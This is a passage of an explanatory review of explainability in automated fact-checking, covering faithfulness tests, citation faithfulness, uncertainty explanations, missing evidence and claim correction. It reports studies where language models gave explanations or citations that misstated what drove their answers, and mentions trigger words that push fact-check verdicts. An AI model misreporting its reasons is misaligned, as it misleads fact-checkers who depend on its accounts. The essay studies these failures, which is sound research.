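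If both premises come from the evidence, the formal definition makes either one redundant, because what remains still counts as an explanation as long as it contains the verdict and some part of the input. A reader would say that neither is redundant, because the argument fails if either is removed. The last step is also slightly too strong, since living for at least two years does not guarantee living for more than two. None of the properties detects this, because the framework does not define what a link means.

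An argumentative explanation consists of arguments, each with premises and a conclusion, that support or attack one another. Dialectical non-circularity rules out loops of support or attack. Dialectical faithfulness requires the balance of arguments to match the model's confidence, so a low-confidence verdict must have either weak arguments in its favour or a stronger argument against it. A simplified version, acceptability, requires the arguments for a confident verdict to withstand every attack and those for an unconfident verdict to fail against at least one. Despite its name, dialectical faithfulness does not test whether the arguments reflect how the model reached its verdict.

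This form suits the windmill claim best. One argument for "false" is that well-placed windmills repay the energy invested in them within three years. An argument for "true" is that badly placed ones may never repay it. The system returned "false" with only 31% certainty, yet its explanation gave only arguments for that verdict. The framework sets no threshold for low confidence, but if 31% counts as low, the explanation would have had to include the opposing argument or present its own arguments as weak.

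### Coherent explanations of false evidence

None of these definitions requires the evidence to be true. PUBHEALTH includes the false claim that children who watch at least 30 minutes of the cartoon *Peppa Pig* a day have a 56% higher probability of developing autism. Suppose a system labelled this claim true and gave this explanation: "Harvard researchers established that watching *Peppa Pig* for at least 30 minutes a day raises a child's probability of developing autism by 56%. A second analysis confirmed that the probability is 56% higher in children who watch for that long."

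Both sentences imply the claim and support the verdict, and they do not contradict each other. The explanation therefore passes all three of the 2020 tests and their repaired versions, even though neither the Harvard study nor the scientist who supposedly published it exists. If the system had retrieved a web page that repeated the hoax, comparing the explanation with that page would not expose the error, and a fact-checker would have to look for the study itself.

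## Faithfulness to the model's own reasons

A fact-checker who finds that the Harvard study does not exist still does not know why the system labelled the *Peppa Pig* claim true. The model might have relied on the web page that repeated the hoax, or learned in training that claims with precise percentages are usually true. A faithful explanation would give the actual reason, but nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it.

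### Explanations with only one of the three qualities

Faithfulness, plausibility and utility often occur together, but none of them guarantees the others. Suppose a system called the windmill claim false mainly because PolitiFact's headline begins with "No". A printout of the weight the model gave each fragment of text could be perfectly faithful, but few readers would understand it, and it would not help them judge the claim.

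A fluent paragraph on how quickly turbines generate the energy used to build them would be plausible but not faithful, because the verdict did not depend on how long this takes. It would also mislead a reader who took the word "could" literally, since it would suggest that even a badly placed windmill must generate that much energy.

A garbled note could be useful without being faithful or plausible if it happened to give the title and page of the book containing Hughes's passage. The model might never have used the book, and the note would convince nobody. But a reader who looked up the page would find the sentences about good and poor sites and could judge the claim correctly.

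Plausibility also varies with the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical explanation whose terminology convinces a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. They recommend recording raters' expertise along with their ratings.

### One model for the verdict and the explanation

Sokol and Flach waive the soundness requirement when the same model both predicts and explains. This exemption makes sense for their own example, a linear regression explained by its weights. Suppose a bank's model multiplies income by 0.4 and debt by −0.7, then adds the results. Those two weights explain the score and are also the entire calculation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model computes.

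A language model that writes both a verdict and an explanation satisfies the wording of the exemption but not the reason for it. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produces "false" with one computation and each token of the explanation with a new one. All these computations use the same parameters, but the later ones produce text that is likely to follow the claim, the documents and the verdict, rather than a record of how the model reached the verdict. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the verdict, but it may have reached the same verdict whatever it wrote.

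*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a mismatch between a model's explanation and its choices. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course, and its explanation cited the equal numbers and a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model swerved. Its choices did not follow the stated principle, even though the same model had produced both the choice and the explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

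The exemption should therefore cover only explanations that are themselves the calculation. For a language model, a developer has to test faithfulness.

### Inserting words and rebuilding inputs

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) devised two tests for free-text explanations. They applied the tests to T5-base, a small language model they had trained to give predictions with explanations on three datasets.

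The first test inserts words:

1. The model gives a prediction and an explanation for the original input.
2. An editing program inserts words until the prediction changes.
3. The researchers check whether the explanation of the new prediction mentions any of the inserted words. If it mentions none, they count it as unfaithful.

One example paired a description of a man in a black suit with the statement "A tall person in a suit." The model labeled the pair neutral, with the explanation that not all men are tall. After the editor changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model labeled the pair a contradiction, with the explanation "A man is not a tall person." Adding "blue" had changed the prediction, but the explanation did not mention the color.

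The researchers used a trained editor together with random adjectives and adverbs, and found such omissions for 31% to 59% of test cases, depending on the model and dataset. They counted only exact words, but one of them read 800 cases and found no paraphrases that the count had missed.

A failure shows that the explanation left out something that made a difference. This conclusion needs some caution, because an inserted word may act indirectly by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. A pass shows much less, since an explanation that repeats the entire input will mention every inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, examined how far developers could game such measures. They also found that, across 75 models, larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure they considered.

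The second test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the prediction. The researchers build a new input from the reasons alone and run the model on it. The explanation is unfaithful if f(r) ≠ f(x), where r is the rebuilt input, x the original and f the model's prediction. In one case, the model had called a statement neutral because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given the rebuilt input, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the first implied the second, which its explanation had denied.

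Rebuilding an input from free text is difficult. Atanasova and colleagues used recurring sentence patterns to rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs in the dataset that this example comes from, and could not rebuild any in a second dataset. With this test, they found unfaithful explanations in 8% to 10% of all cases in the first dataset and in 23% to 40% in a third dataset, where the model had to pick which of two sentences defied common sense.

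For the windmill claim, a tester could replace the two documents with the three points of the verdict explanation. If the verdict changed to "not enough information", the points would be insufficient. If it stayed "false", the tester would not know whether the model had relied on the points or on what it memorised in training.

Atanasova and colleagues also compared joint models, which produce the prediction and the explanation together, with pairs of separate models. Sharing a model did not guarantee faithfulness. The joint models failed the insertion test in 31% to 51% of cases, only somewhat less often than the separate models, which failed in 36% to 59%. On the rebuilding test with the common-sense dataset, the joint models failed more often, in 37% to 40% of cases against 23% to 29%. This is direct evidence against extending Sokol and Flach's exemption to models that write their own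 explanations.

### Guiding explanations with highlights

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, tried to make explanations more faithful instead of only measuring them. Their method, which also forms a chapter of Sun's thesis, has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the label only.
2. Use its attention weights to find the words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases that mattered most to the prediction.
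3. Link these in a graph.
4. Insert an extra layer that passes information along the graph's links, and train the enlarged model to produce both a label and an explanation.

The researchers ran the insertion test with random adjectives. With T5-large as the underlying model, the share of all cases with an unfaithful explanation fell from 17.7% to 10.1% on the dataset of paired sentences, and from 69.0% to 57.5% on the common-sense dataset.

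The second improvement owes little to better explanations. The overall rate fell mainly because insertions changed the prediction less often, in about 63% of cases instead of 75%. Among common-sense cases in which the inserted word did change the prediction, the share of explanations that failed to mention it fell only from 92.4% to 90.5%. On the paired sentences, this share fell further, from 47.7% to 33.3%.

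The highlights also come from the first model, while the explanation accompanies the enlarged model's label, so the method assumes that both models rely on the same words. Yuan and colleagues tested the method only on T5 and BART, which have a separate component for reading the input. Most current language models lack that component, so the method would need substantial changes to work with them.

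### Citations the model did not use

The same problem occurs with citations, where it matters more to fact-checkers. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, in which the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, in which the model relied on the document. A model can generate an answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that supports it. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful.

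Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and better controls. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited for that answer, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

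The citation moved in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Other developers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these did about as badly. The experiment could only detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so the training may have had a smaller benefit.

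A citation that moves shows that the model was matching words, but one that stays in place may still be unfaithful, because the model may have known the answer without the passages. A reader of a fact-check could open an unfaithful citation, find that it supports the statement, and never learn that the verdict did not depend on it.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues measured faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, as Hong and Roth did with human readers. Here the observers were five other language models. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

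(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 80% of answers correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease and income. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about its behaviour. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer were less helpful, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of how they make decisions, contrary to the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs.

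However, between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The questions came from tables of personal data and had only two possible answers, so the figures may not apply to verdicts on real claims. The test also measures how well an explanation helps observers predict the model's behaviour, and an explanation can do this well without describing the computation behind that behaviour.

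### Reasoning written before the answer

Researchers have more ways to test chain-of-thought reasoning, because it comes before the answer and they can tamper with it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared six measures:

| Measure | What the researchers do | Expected result if the reasoning is faithful |
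|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | The model becomes less sure of its answer |
| Adding a mistake | Put an error in one step and let the model continue | The model becomes less sure of its answer |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The model becomes less sure of its answer |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
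| Input contributions | Estimate how much each input word contributed to the reasoning and to the answer | The two sets of contributions match |
| Unlearning | Make the model forget the knowledge used in one step | The answer changes |

The study, another chapter of Sun's thesis, tested whether these measures capture the same thing. The researchers generated several chains of reasoning per question, scored them on one measure and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. They then checked whether the model's scores on the other measures rose too.

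Training on one measure often failed to improve scores on the others. Among the first four measures, training on one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on a science dataset and 51 of 72 on a logic dataset. Training on the added-mistakes measure lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 comparisons. Training on the unlearning measure worked better, raising the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. The models had four to eight billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions, so larger models writing about open-ended claims may behave differently.

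An improvement on one measure therefore does not show that the reasoning is more faithful in general. Sun and colleagues note that no gold standard exists, because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. They also cite *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), which found that measures often gave different results for the same text and probably capture whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model's outputs could be consistent and still misdescribe its internal workings.

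These tests also require the fact-checking system to write its explanation before the verdict. An explanation written afterward cannot have influenced the verdict, so cutting it short or adding errors to it would reveal nothing.

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a broader objection to tests that alter a model's input. Removing a comma can change a language model's output, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a changed verdict may be unrelated to the content of the edit. Repeating each run and including harmless edits for comparison would help. Khan and Bhuyan similarly checked how often the model cited a passage when they had planted nothing in it.

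### Changing the claim and changing the facts

Some researchers ask a model to supply its own counterfactual explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model edits the input within a set limit, aiming to change its own prediction, and the researchers feed the edited text back to check whether the prediction changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to ten open models and also considers whether the edits are as small as possible.

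A causal explanation identifies what produced the verdict. A single counterfactual is only partial evidence of that, because it shows that one change made a difference but not how. It can also miss a cause. Both windmill documents favour "false", so removing either one might not change the verdict even if the model had used both. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures faithfulness using many counterfactuals. It estimates how much each concept in a question affects the model's answer, then compares this with how often the model's explanations attribute an effect to that concept.

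In fact-checking, it matters what the tester changes:

| Change | Windmill example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the claim | "A *badly placed* windmill could spin until it falls apart" | How the model judges a different claim |
| A figure in the evidence | "Thirty years" in place of "three years" | Whether the model relies on that passage |
| The facts | Turbines wear out before repaying their energy | Whether the original claim would then be true |

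A bank applicant who earns more is still the same applicant, but adding a word to a claim usually makes it a new claim, which may have a different truth value. If adding "badly placed" changes the verdict, the model may be judging both claims correctly. The original claim would be true, with no change to its wording, if turbines really did wear out too soon. Testers can't change the facts, and the model has access to them only through its documents and training, so the closest substitute is to edit a document. But a model that kept its verdict after reading "thirty years" might be ignoring the document or might reasonably distrust it.

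A fact-checking model can reach a verdict because of something that has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Atanasova (2022), in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, describes a method that searches for trigger words that push a model's verdict from "supports" to "refutes". A language model then writes new claims that contain a trigger word but are still supported by the evidence. A faithful explanation of the resulting error would have to name the trigger word, even though the word is no reason to think the claim false. An explanation that cited only relevant-seeming evidence would hide what caused the error.

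### Whether readers need faithful explanations

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" when a person uses an AI system's advice to make a decision. Applied to fact-checking, the argument runs as follows:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to help a person judge a particular claim correctly.
2. It does this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the verdict.
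3. Whether the evidence supports the verdict does not depend on how the model reached it.
4. The person can check the evidence and will do so.
5. Therefore the explanation need not be faithful.

Fok and Weld illustrate the second premise with a maze. If a system outputs that a route exists and draws it, a person can confirm the answer by following the line, without knowing how the system found the route. They also reviewed 29 experimental tasks. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no such benefit, or the benefit was unclear. However, Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves, and mazes and trivia questions differ from predicting reoffending in many other ways. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) has since proposed a direct measure of whether a justification helps people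 tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The third premise is sound. Evidence 2 supports the windmill verdict to the same degree whether or not the model read it. The other premises are weaker.

Readers can check only the evidence an explanation shows them. Suppose a search found ten documents, three of which described turbines that never generated as much energy as was used to make them, and the explanation cited only the other seven. The verdict could be one-sided even if every citation were accurate. A search log would show the three missing documents, but not why the model had discounted them.

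Some verdicts are also much harder to verify than others. Fok and Weld point out that a faulty route through a maze does not prove that no route exists. If the windmill claim is that no windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build, one good source about a single turbine that did is enough to verify "false". If the claim is only that a windmill *could* fail to do so, verifying "false" would mean ruling out any site poor enough to make one fail. No set of citations can do that, so the reader has to trust the system's search and judgement.

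The first premise is too narrow for an organisation that will use a system repeatedly. A fact-checker who examined the evidence on windmills might well accept the verdict without noticing that the model had relied on the word "No" in a headline. Checking the evidence every time would catch the individual errors this reliance causes on other claims, but a faithful explanation could reveal their cause. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how well its reasoning will generalise, but they exclude those uses from their argument.

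The fourth premise fails whenever someone reads only the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Faithfulness would protect these readers only some of the time. "The headline begins with No" is obviously a bad reason, but a faithful report that the model had relied on a web page about a Harvard study might seem reasonable.

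Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to evaluate a model's explanations as arguments, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are compatible if the danger lies in acting on an explanation without checking it, because a doctor who confirms each piece of evidence is acting on the evidence rather than on the explanation.

The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed were also divided. A Polish fact-checker would accept clues that did not reflect a detection tool's inner workings, because she could use them to show readers why a video was probably fake. Fok and Weld's argument works well in her case because readers can look at the suspicious clip for themselves. An American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology" and would need to be confident in it first. Another Polish fact-checker said that an opaque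 tool might offer a justification but gave him no reason to believe it.

Developers can avoid part of the dispute by limiting an explanation to statements about the documents, which readers can check. They should test any statement about the model, such as the windmill explanations' opening line about "the most impact", before including it. For example, they can remove the evidence it names and see whether the verdict changes.

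## Uncertainty and missing evidence

The windmill verdict came with a certainty of 31%. A reader could not tell from that number whether the documents disagreed, a decisive document was missing, a source was unreliable, or the model might have returned another verdict on a second run. A fact-checker needs to respond differently to each problem, so an explanation has to identify which one applies.

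### Four causes of an uncertain verdict

| Cause | What the explanation should contain | What a fact-checker can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources conflict | The conflicting statements, who made each and when, and whether a difference in date, definition or method accounts for the conflict | Decide which source answers the claim |
| Evidence is missing | Where the system searched, which part of the claim remains open and what would settle it | Look for the missing document or ask an expert |
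| A source is unreliable | The reason for doubting it, and whether the verdict would stand without it | Find a better source for the same fact |
| The model is unstable | How often the verdict changed when the system repeated the check or reordered the documents | Disregard the verdict and read the evidence |

Sources can conflict for several reasons, and these can overlap. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of conflicting documents from earlier datasets. Pages that give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, may each be right for their own date. In another example, some passages name Barack Obama as the author of *Dreams From My Father* and others wrongly name Joe Biden. In a third, writers disagree about whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and they may never settle the matter. "Sources disagree" would be true in all three cases, but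 the fact-checker would still have to work out what kind of disagreement it was.

Instability is the hardest cause to notice because a single run does not reveal it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model the same passages in five different orders for each of 300 claims. All five verdicts agreed for only 200 of the claims. The same team's *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that even identical requests sometimes received different verdicts, possibly because of how the server reused earlier computations.

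Sokol and Flach want every explanation to list its sources of uncertainty, because nobody should expect a sensible explanation of a poor prediction. The model's confidence is one item the list could include, so a system that reports only a confidence percentage meets the requirement partly at best.

### What an entropy score measures

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* introduces CLUE, a method for explaining a model's uncertainty in words. It starts from entropy. The model gives each possible label a raw score z, and two formulas turn these scores into probabilities and then into a single number:

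P(yᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

u = −Σᵢ P(yᵢ) log P(yᵢ)

Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "refutes", 1 for "neutral" and 0 for "supports". The probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.27 + 0.34 + 0.22 = 0.83. The minimum is 0, when one label has all the probability, and the maximum for three labels is about 1.10.

Entropy does not depend on which label has which probability. A model that assigns 48% each to "supports" and "refutes" and 4% to "neutral" has an entropy of 0.83, and so does one that assigns 48% each to "refutes" and "neutral" and 4% to "supports". The first split might come from conflicting documents and the second from missing evidence. Showing all three probabilities would at least let readers see which split the model produced.

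Whether a low-entropy verdict is probably right depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system gives 100 verdicts with 80% confidence and only 60 are right, it is overconfident. According to the research reviewed in the CLUE paper, language models are often overconfident when they state their confidence in words or numbers. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" also often fail to match the model's probabilities, and can make readers overestimate its confidence.

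An uncalibrated score can still be useful for deciding which claims to pass to a person if wrong verdicts tend to score lower than right ones. Abdaljalil and Serpedin (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested six models on scientific claims and questions and found that withholding the least confident answers substantially reduced the error rate among the rest. But a reader who sees "80%" beside a verdict will probably take it as the chance that the verdict is right, so developers should show scores as percentages only after checking them against verdicts known to be right or wrong.

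### How CLUE explains a score

For a claim and two evidence passages, CLUE works as follows:

1. It computes the entropy of the model's verdict.
2. It compares the claim with each passage, and the passages with each other. For each comparison, it takes the attention weights from the part of the model's final layer that matters most to the verdict. A clustering algorithm groups words that these weights link strongly, and neighbouring words in a group form a span.
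3. A second model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair of spans as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The fact-checking model receives the three most important pairs with their labels, along with three worked examples. It returns a verdict and explains how each pair affected its certainty.

A second version also steers the model as it generates text, by sharply reducing the weight that 100 attention heads (the components that compute attention weights) give to every word outside the chosen spans. The researchers selected these heads by switching off each head in turn and measuring how much the entropy changed.

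Two of these steps weaken the link between the explanation and the fact-checking model's uncertainty. The second step selects spans that matter to the verdict, which may not be the ones that caused the model's uncertainty. In the third, GPT-4o decides whether two spans conflict, but the fact-checking model may have treated the pair differently.

The researchers tested CLUE on 600 cases from HealthVer, which pairs health claims with scientific evidence, and 600 from DRUID, which pairs real-world claims with web pages. They used three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. The baseline prompt asked the model to find the three most influential pairs of spans itself.

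The faithfulness test was a version of the word-insertion test that measured how much each inserted word changed the entropy, rather than whether it changed the verdict. A positive correlation means explanations tend to mention the words that affected the model's uncertainty most. The table gives the range over the three models and two datasets.

| Measure | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
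|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between mentions and entropy changes | −0.130 to −0.028 | 0.005 to 0.089 | 0.020 to 0.102 |
| Supplied pairs that the explanation mentions | Not applicable | 8% to 34% | 15% to 44% |
| Explanations that imply the model's verdict | 53% to 74% | 61% to 82% | 68% to 85% |

CLUE improved on the baseline in every setting, but even the highest correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation in entropy changes. The explanations also left out most of the pairs the model was told to discuss. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the method, since a reasoning model tested on HealthVer reached 0.12 with the baseline prompt and 0.18 with steering.

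Errors in the early steps carried over into the explanations. Of the 150 pairs the researchers inspected, 35 contained a fragment such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o mislabelled 21 pairs, and 13 of these appeared in the final text. The uncertainty explanation for the windmill claim has similar faults, including a misread headline.

The human results are weaker than they first appear. Twelve people ranked the baseline and both CLUE explanations for 40 claims. A CLUE explanation came first 68% of the time for overall quality and up to 76% for other criteria. But because two of the three explanations were from CLUE, random ranking would put one of them first about 67% of the time. The participants also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, 16 of the 20 agreement scores were below 0.1.

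CLUE is therefore modestly better at reporting which passages affected a score, but it covers only one of the four causes. It compares texts that are present, so it cannot detect a missing document. It also does not cover gaps in the model's knowledge or conflicts between the documents and what the model memorised in training. Sun proposes that future explanations state whether this memorised knowledge contributed to the verdict.

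### What "not enough evidence" can mean

A verdict of "not enough evidence" often results from a fault in the system rather than a real lack of evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* traced the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict. In one condition, which used small collections where the right passages were easy to find, the system wrongly labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained in 15 of these cases, and an automatic check overruled its decision in the other 18.

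One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but the model entered "supported" as its verdict. A program then looked for a passage supporting the claim, found none, and changed the verdict to "not enough information". It would have been false to explain this verdict by saying that no evidence was available, because the system had retrieved evidence against the claim.

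Missing evidence mattered more in a realistic search of the full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, where accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. An explanation therefore needs to show whether the search found nothing, the model classified the evidence as inconclusive, or a rule blocked the verdict.

The wording of a prompt can also determine how a system labels a claim when evidence is missing. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a system built on small language models, instructs its model to label a claim as refuted if no credible source supports it. Another system could find the same documents and return "not enough evidence". ClaimCheck's rule puts the burden of proof on the speaker, as PolitiFact does, and an explanation that relies on this rule has to state it.

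### Detecting insufficient and conflicting evidence

Models are poor at recognising when they lack evidence, though they err in different directions. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), models judged about 90% of claims to be true, false or something in between, often when the search had not returned the relevant fact-check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites two possible reasons. Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain, and the usual grading rewards guessing more than admitting uncertainty.

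By contrast, the models that Pavlíček and colleagues tested on fixed passages answered "not enough information" too often. That was the correct label for 45 of the 300 claims, which came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real fact-checks. A model with 9 billion parameters returned it 93 times and was right 33 times. A larger model from the same family returned it 151 times and was right 38 times.

The researchers then removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The smaller model still returned a definite verdict on 43 claims and the larger one on 21. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, since a model can already have learned the answer and most of the verdicts matched the correct label. But the larger model gave definite verdicts less often even when the relevant evidence was present, so its lower count does not mean that it was better at detecting when evidence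 was missing.

The models did even worse on another 45 claims, whose correct label was conflicting evidence. The smaller model recognised seven of them, and none of the three larger models recognised more than one.

A program can detect conflicting evidence better if it checks each document separately. Liu and colleagues split a text into individual statements and use a language model to label whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each statement. A statement has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. On 2,293 test cases, 98% of the conflicts the program reported were real, and it found 90% of all real conflicts.

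The method also measures how one-sided a conflict is, using the ratio D⁻ ÷ (D⁺ + D⁻), where D⁺ is the number of supporting documents and D⁻ the number of contradicting ones. A statement with nine documents for it and one against scores 0.1, while an even split scores 0.5. The ratio gives every document equal weight, so an invented passage counts as much as an official record, and ten copies of one report count ten times.

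Liu and colleagues also tested whether models acknowledge conflicts when they write answers. They gave three models contradictory passages on 100 contentious questions. About half the statements in the answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking for balance barely helped. The share of such statements fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4-Mini, and the strongest request raised it for another model. A developer who wants an explanation to cover a conflict should therefore detect the conflict first and give the model the conflicting documents, as CLUE does with spans.

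### Explaining what is missing

Most of the methods that Kotonya and Toni surveyed build an explanation from parts of the input. When the decisive evidence is missing, they have nothing to extract, because the retrieved documents don't list what the search failed to find. A language model can write "no reliable data exist", but this is a guess without a record of the search.

*MiniVer-V* (2026), a system for checking short videos, returns "insufficient" only after it has checked all the candidate evidence and not found enough. The explanation can therefore describe how the system reached that verdict. Evidence may still exist elsewhere, so the explanation should also state which collection the system searched.

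A system can identify what evidence is missing by splitting the claim into parts. Abdaljalil and Serpedin's method, for example, breaks a scientific claim into minimal conditions and checks each against the evidence. Any condition that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts is a gap the explanation should report.

Suppose the windmill meme had claimed that one windmill in ten never repays the energy used to build it. A useful explanation might contain:

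- **The search:** the system looked for studies of turbines' lifetime energy use in two named databases, with the search terms and date.
- **The gap:** the studies give average energy returns, but not the share of turbines that fail to break even.
- **What would settle it:** output records for a representative sample of turbines, with the energy used to build each one.

If nothing could settle a claim, for example because it concerns an unrecorded private conversation, the explanation should state that too.

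Identifying the missing evidence helps even when the system is too cautious. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' study was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but did not include the men's names. The smaller model accepted the claim, while the larger one returned "not enough information" with an explanation that the names were missing. The correct label was "supported", but a fact-checker who read that explanation would know that only the names still needed checking.

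### Whether explanations of uncertainty confuse readers

Explaining uncertainty makes a text longer, which conflicts with Sokol and Flach's own requirement of parsimony, and may leave readers unsure what to believe. An explanation also risks false balance if it gives one weak dissenting source as much space as nine strong ones. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's fact-checks did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones, and an "unsure" answer was not neutral in its effect.

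The objection is strong against explanations that list fragments of text. A reader of the windmill check cannot use the information that "expended to" resembles "invested in building", though a developer might use it to find a fault. The objection is much weaker against a sentence that names a gap in the evidence. Leaving that sentence out would make the explanation easier to read, but it would also make the verdict seem more secure than it is.

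A bare "unsure" also differs from an explanation of what is uncertain and why, so the headline experiment does not settle the matter. Neither do the CLUE experiments, which compared explanations of uncertainty with one another, not with a plain percentage or a short hedge.

A sensible compromise is to include only the uncertainty that could change the verdict in the main text and link to the rest. For the windmill claim, one sentence would be enough: "This is false of windmills in general, but the evidence does not show how many stand at sites where they will never generate as much energy as was used to build them."

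## Correction, timing and impartiality

A reader who learns that the windmill claim is misleading may want to know what to say instead, whether the claim was ever accurate, and whether the checker treated both sides fairly. Kotonya and Toni's requirements of actionability, chronology and impartiality address these concerns. No system in their audit met the first two, and only the two rule-based systems received credit for the third. Language models can now write corrections, search by date and adopt a neutral tone, so the harder problem is deciding what would count as success.

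### What a reader can do with a verdict

A verdict of "false" alone gives a reader a reason to stop sharing a claim, but no correct information to replace it. For the claim that Elon Musk founded Chevrolet, an explanation can mark "Elon Musk" as the false part, state that William Durant founded the company, or link to a reliable history of it. Marking the error shows the reader which part to discard. The corrected claim gives them something to post in reply, and the link gives sceptical readers a reason to accept it.

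*FinGrAct* scores these separately. A language model splits the claim into parts, identifies the false ones and checks whether the explanation detects and corrects each error. Detection, correction and links earn up to two points each. Links earn one point if they work, half a point if the pages are relevant and half a point if the pages support the correction, so a working link to an irrelevant page still earns one of the two points. In a test on 203 claims, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.33 for the better of two general-purpose scoring methods. The model had no web access in that test and judged the links from memory.

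*CAAFC* uses a seven-point version, with up to three points for links, and rewrites any explanation that scores below four. An explanation with excellent links would score four even if it identified only some of the errors and corrected none. Most of the system's explanations scored six or seven, but these scores are not independent evidence of quality, because the scorer's feedback guided the rewriting.

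Often there is nothing to correct. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to verify. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of those to be true. A reader who doubted an accurate post needs a reason to believe it, but a scoring scheme built around errors gives an explanation little credit for providing one.

### How software corrects a claim

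Some methods mask the words that seem wrong and have a model fill the gaps from the evidence. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) uses masking to guide a language model and instructs it to stay faithful to the evidence, change little and leave correct claims unedited.

*CECOR* (2026) sets four conditions for a correction: it must be fluent, be fully supported by the evidence, remove every factual inconsistency and keep as much of the original claim as possible. Training a model to do this normally requires many false claims paired with corrections, which are scarce. CECOR creates these pairs by breaking a correct claim into reasoning steps, inserting an error into one or more of them and reassembling the result into a false claim. The model learns to reverse this process, then trains on false claims from existing datasets.

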